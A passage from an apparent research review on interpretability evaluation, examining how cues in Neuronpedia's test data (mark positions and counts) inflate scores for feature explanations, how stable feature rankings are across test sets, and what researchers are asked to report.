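where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between the share of correct examples and the share of wrong examples that have some given property of their marks. Suppose 60% of correct examples and 20% of wrong ones have two marks, and all the others have four. TV is then 0.4, and no rule can score above 0.70. The rule "accept if there are two marks" reaches that limit, since it accepts 60% of the correct examples and rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

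If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is 0 and every rule that uses only the marks scores exactly 0.5. A pipeline could achieve this by copying the mark positions of a randomly chosen correct example onto each wrong one. A scorer would then have to use the text or the explanation to do better than guessing. The author derived this remedy but did not build a test set with it.

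The centre rule's lead over the language models is less certain than it appears in the table. Neuronpedia's runs don't record which tokens were marked, so the author rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks on wrong examples instead fell at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 on average and beat the stored score on only 523 of 1,001 runs. The mark-count rule doesn't depend on the positions, so its score of 0.969 is more certain.

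### Higher scores, but not clearly a different order

A cue in the test data is harmful only if it changes a conclusion. It could make all the scores too high without changing the ranking of the features, or it could favour some features over others.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested this on new texts for 49 GPT-2 Small features, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text cut so that the strongest activation fell at a random position. On these windows, a centre rule got an average correlation of 0.003. The best rule that used one fixed position for all features got 0.015, even though that position was chosen after the results were known.

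The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On the new windows, Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations from other features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models therefore used the explanations, so a high score on Neuronpedia's texts may come partly from real understanding, even though a simple rule could match that score.

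Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's texts, at 0.478, than on the new windows, where 44 of the 49 features scored lower. But the features ranked similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's texts had a correlation of 0.512 with those of the centre rule. Under a criterion fixed in advance, the cue would count as harmful if the second correlation clearly exceeded the first. The second correlation was 0.22 lower, with an interval for the difference from −0.52 to 0.06.

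A rank correlation of 0.732 means that about 23% of pairs of features swap places between the two orders, by the calculation used for the correlation table. Noise alone doesn't explain all of this. The two halves of each test set agreed with each other at 0.93 and 0.89, and if we treat those figures as reliabilities, correcting for noise raises 0.732 only to about 0.81. Besides the difference in the cue, the new windows are almost four times as long, and half of them are random text, compared with a fifth of Neuronpedia's. Any of these differences could have changed the order or lowered the scores.

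The author also checked whether the language models on Neuronpedia used the cues. Each of three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 correct examples with no mark on the centre token, and all three rejected the five wrong examples with a mark there. These counts are tiny, but they give no sign that the models relied on whether the centre token was marked. The models tended to be more accurate on features where the mark-count rule was accurate, with Spearman correlations of about 0.3. This could mean that the models used the number of marks, or that both the models and the rule do better on features that fire sharply on a few tokens.

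A language model with no feedback can't learn that four marks usually mean a wrong example, but a model trained on the data does. A small scorer trained on Neuronpedia's texts got an average correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without any explanations got 0.438, 83% as much. On the new windows, the score of the scorer trained with explanations fell to 0.193. Data with cues is therefore riskier for training a scorer, or an explainer rewarded with its scores, than for evaluating an existing model.

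The audit also tested whether the same explanation of a feature scored best on both sets of texts, which correlations across features can't measure. Jev scored 105 Neuronpedia explanations, two or more for each of the 49 features, on both sets. The same explanation scored best on both for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. The differences could easily be noise, because the best explanation changed about as often between two halves of one set. About ten texts per feature were too few to show whether the choice of set changes the ranking of explanations.

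All these ranking results come from one scorer on 49 features of one dictionary. On artificial scores, the harm test reliably detected a cue only when the cue supplied about 60% or more of the mixture, so it could have missed a weaker effect on the ranking. The ranking test also used simulation scores, while the best-supported cue, the number of marks, affects fuzzing. The results therefore leave open whether published rankings are wrong.

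### Separating the right text from the right token

The sequence-order cue matters most when researchers compare simulators. Jev's score of 0.331 on the new windows consists of 0.285 from within texts and 0.045 from differences between texts, according to the formula used to explain why detection and simulation have little in common. Most of the score therefore comes from finding the active tokens.

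On OpenAI's data, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4's published simulator scored 0.160. Of Jev's 0.037 lead, 0.027 comes from judging which excerpts are strongly activating and 0.010 from differences within excerpts. The lead disappears under Spearman correlation (0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4). Both simulators scored below 0.288, the average score of a predictor that knows each excerpt's true average activation but nothing about its tokens.

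### What researchers should report

Van der Ben and colleagues ask for five pieces of information with every set of scores:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws, or an acknowledgement that there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap between the highest-scoring features in different runs

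They also propose repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting a difference between dictionaries, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between the top features is less than twice what chance would give. In their own experiments, none of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model. Five draws would raise the estimated price of detection for 100,000 features from $588 to about $2,900.

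*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get on the same items without using the explanation. It also recommends counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the score beats that rule and falls to the rule's level or lower when the scorer gets the wrong explanation. For simulation, researchers should also report how much of the score comes from within texts. Test texts should have the activation peak at a random position, and wrong examples should have the same pattern of marks as correct ones. Researchers should also give the model its usual beginning-of-text marker when recording activations. Activations recomputed on Neuronpedia's texts had a median correlation with the stored values of 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

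Repeating a run would not reveal a cue in the test data, because a rule that accepts marks at the centre would do well on every draw of centred windows. Comparing a scorer with that rule would not reveal an unstable ranking of features, since the scorer can beat the rule on average while the features it ranks highest change with each draw. Neither set of recommendations covers intervention scores, and Van der Ben and colleagues leave the reliability of causal tests to future work.
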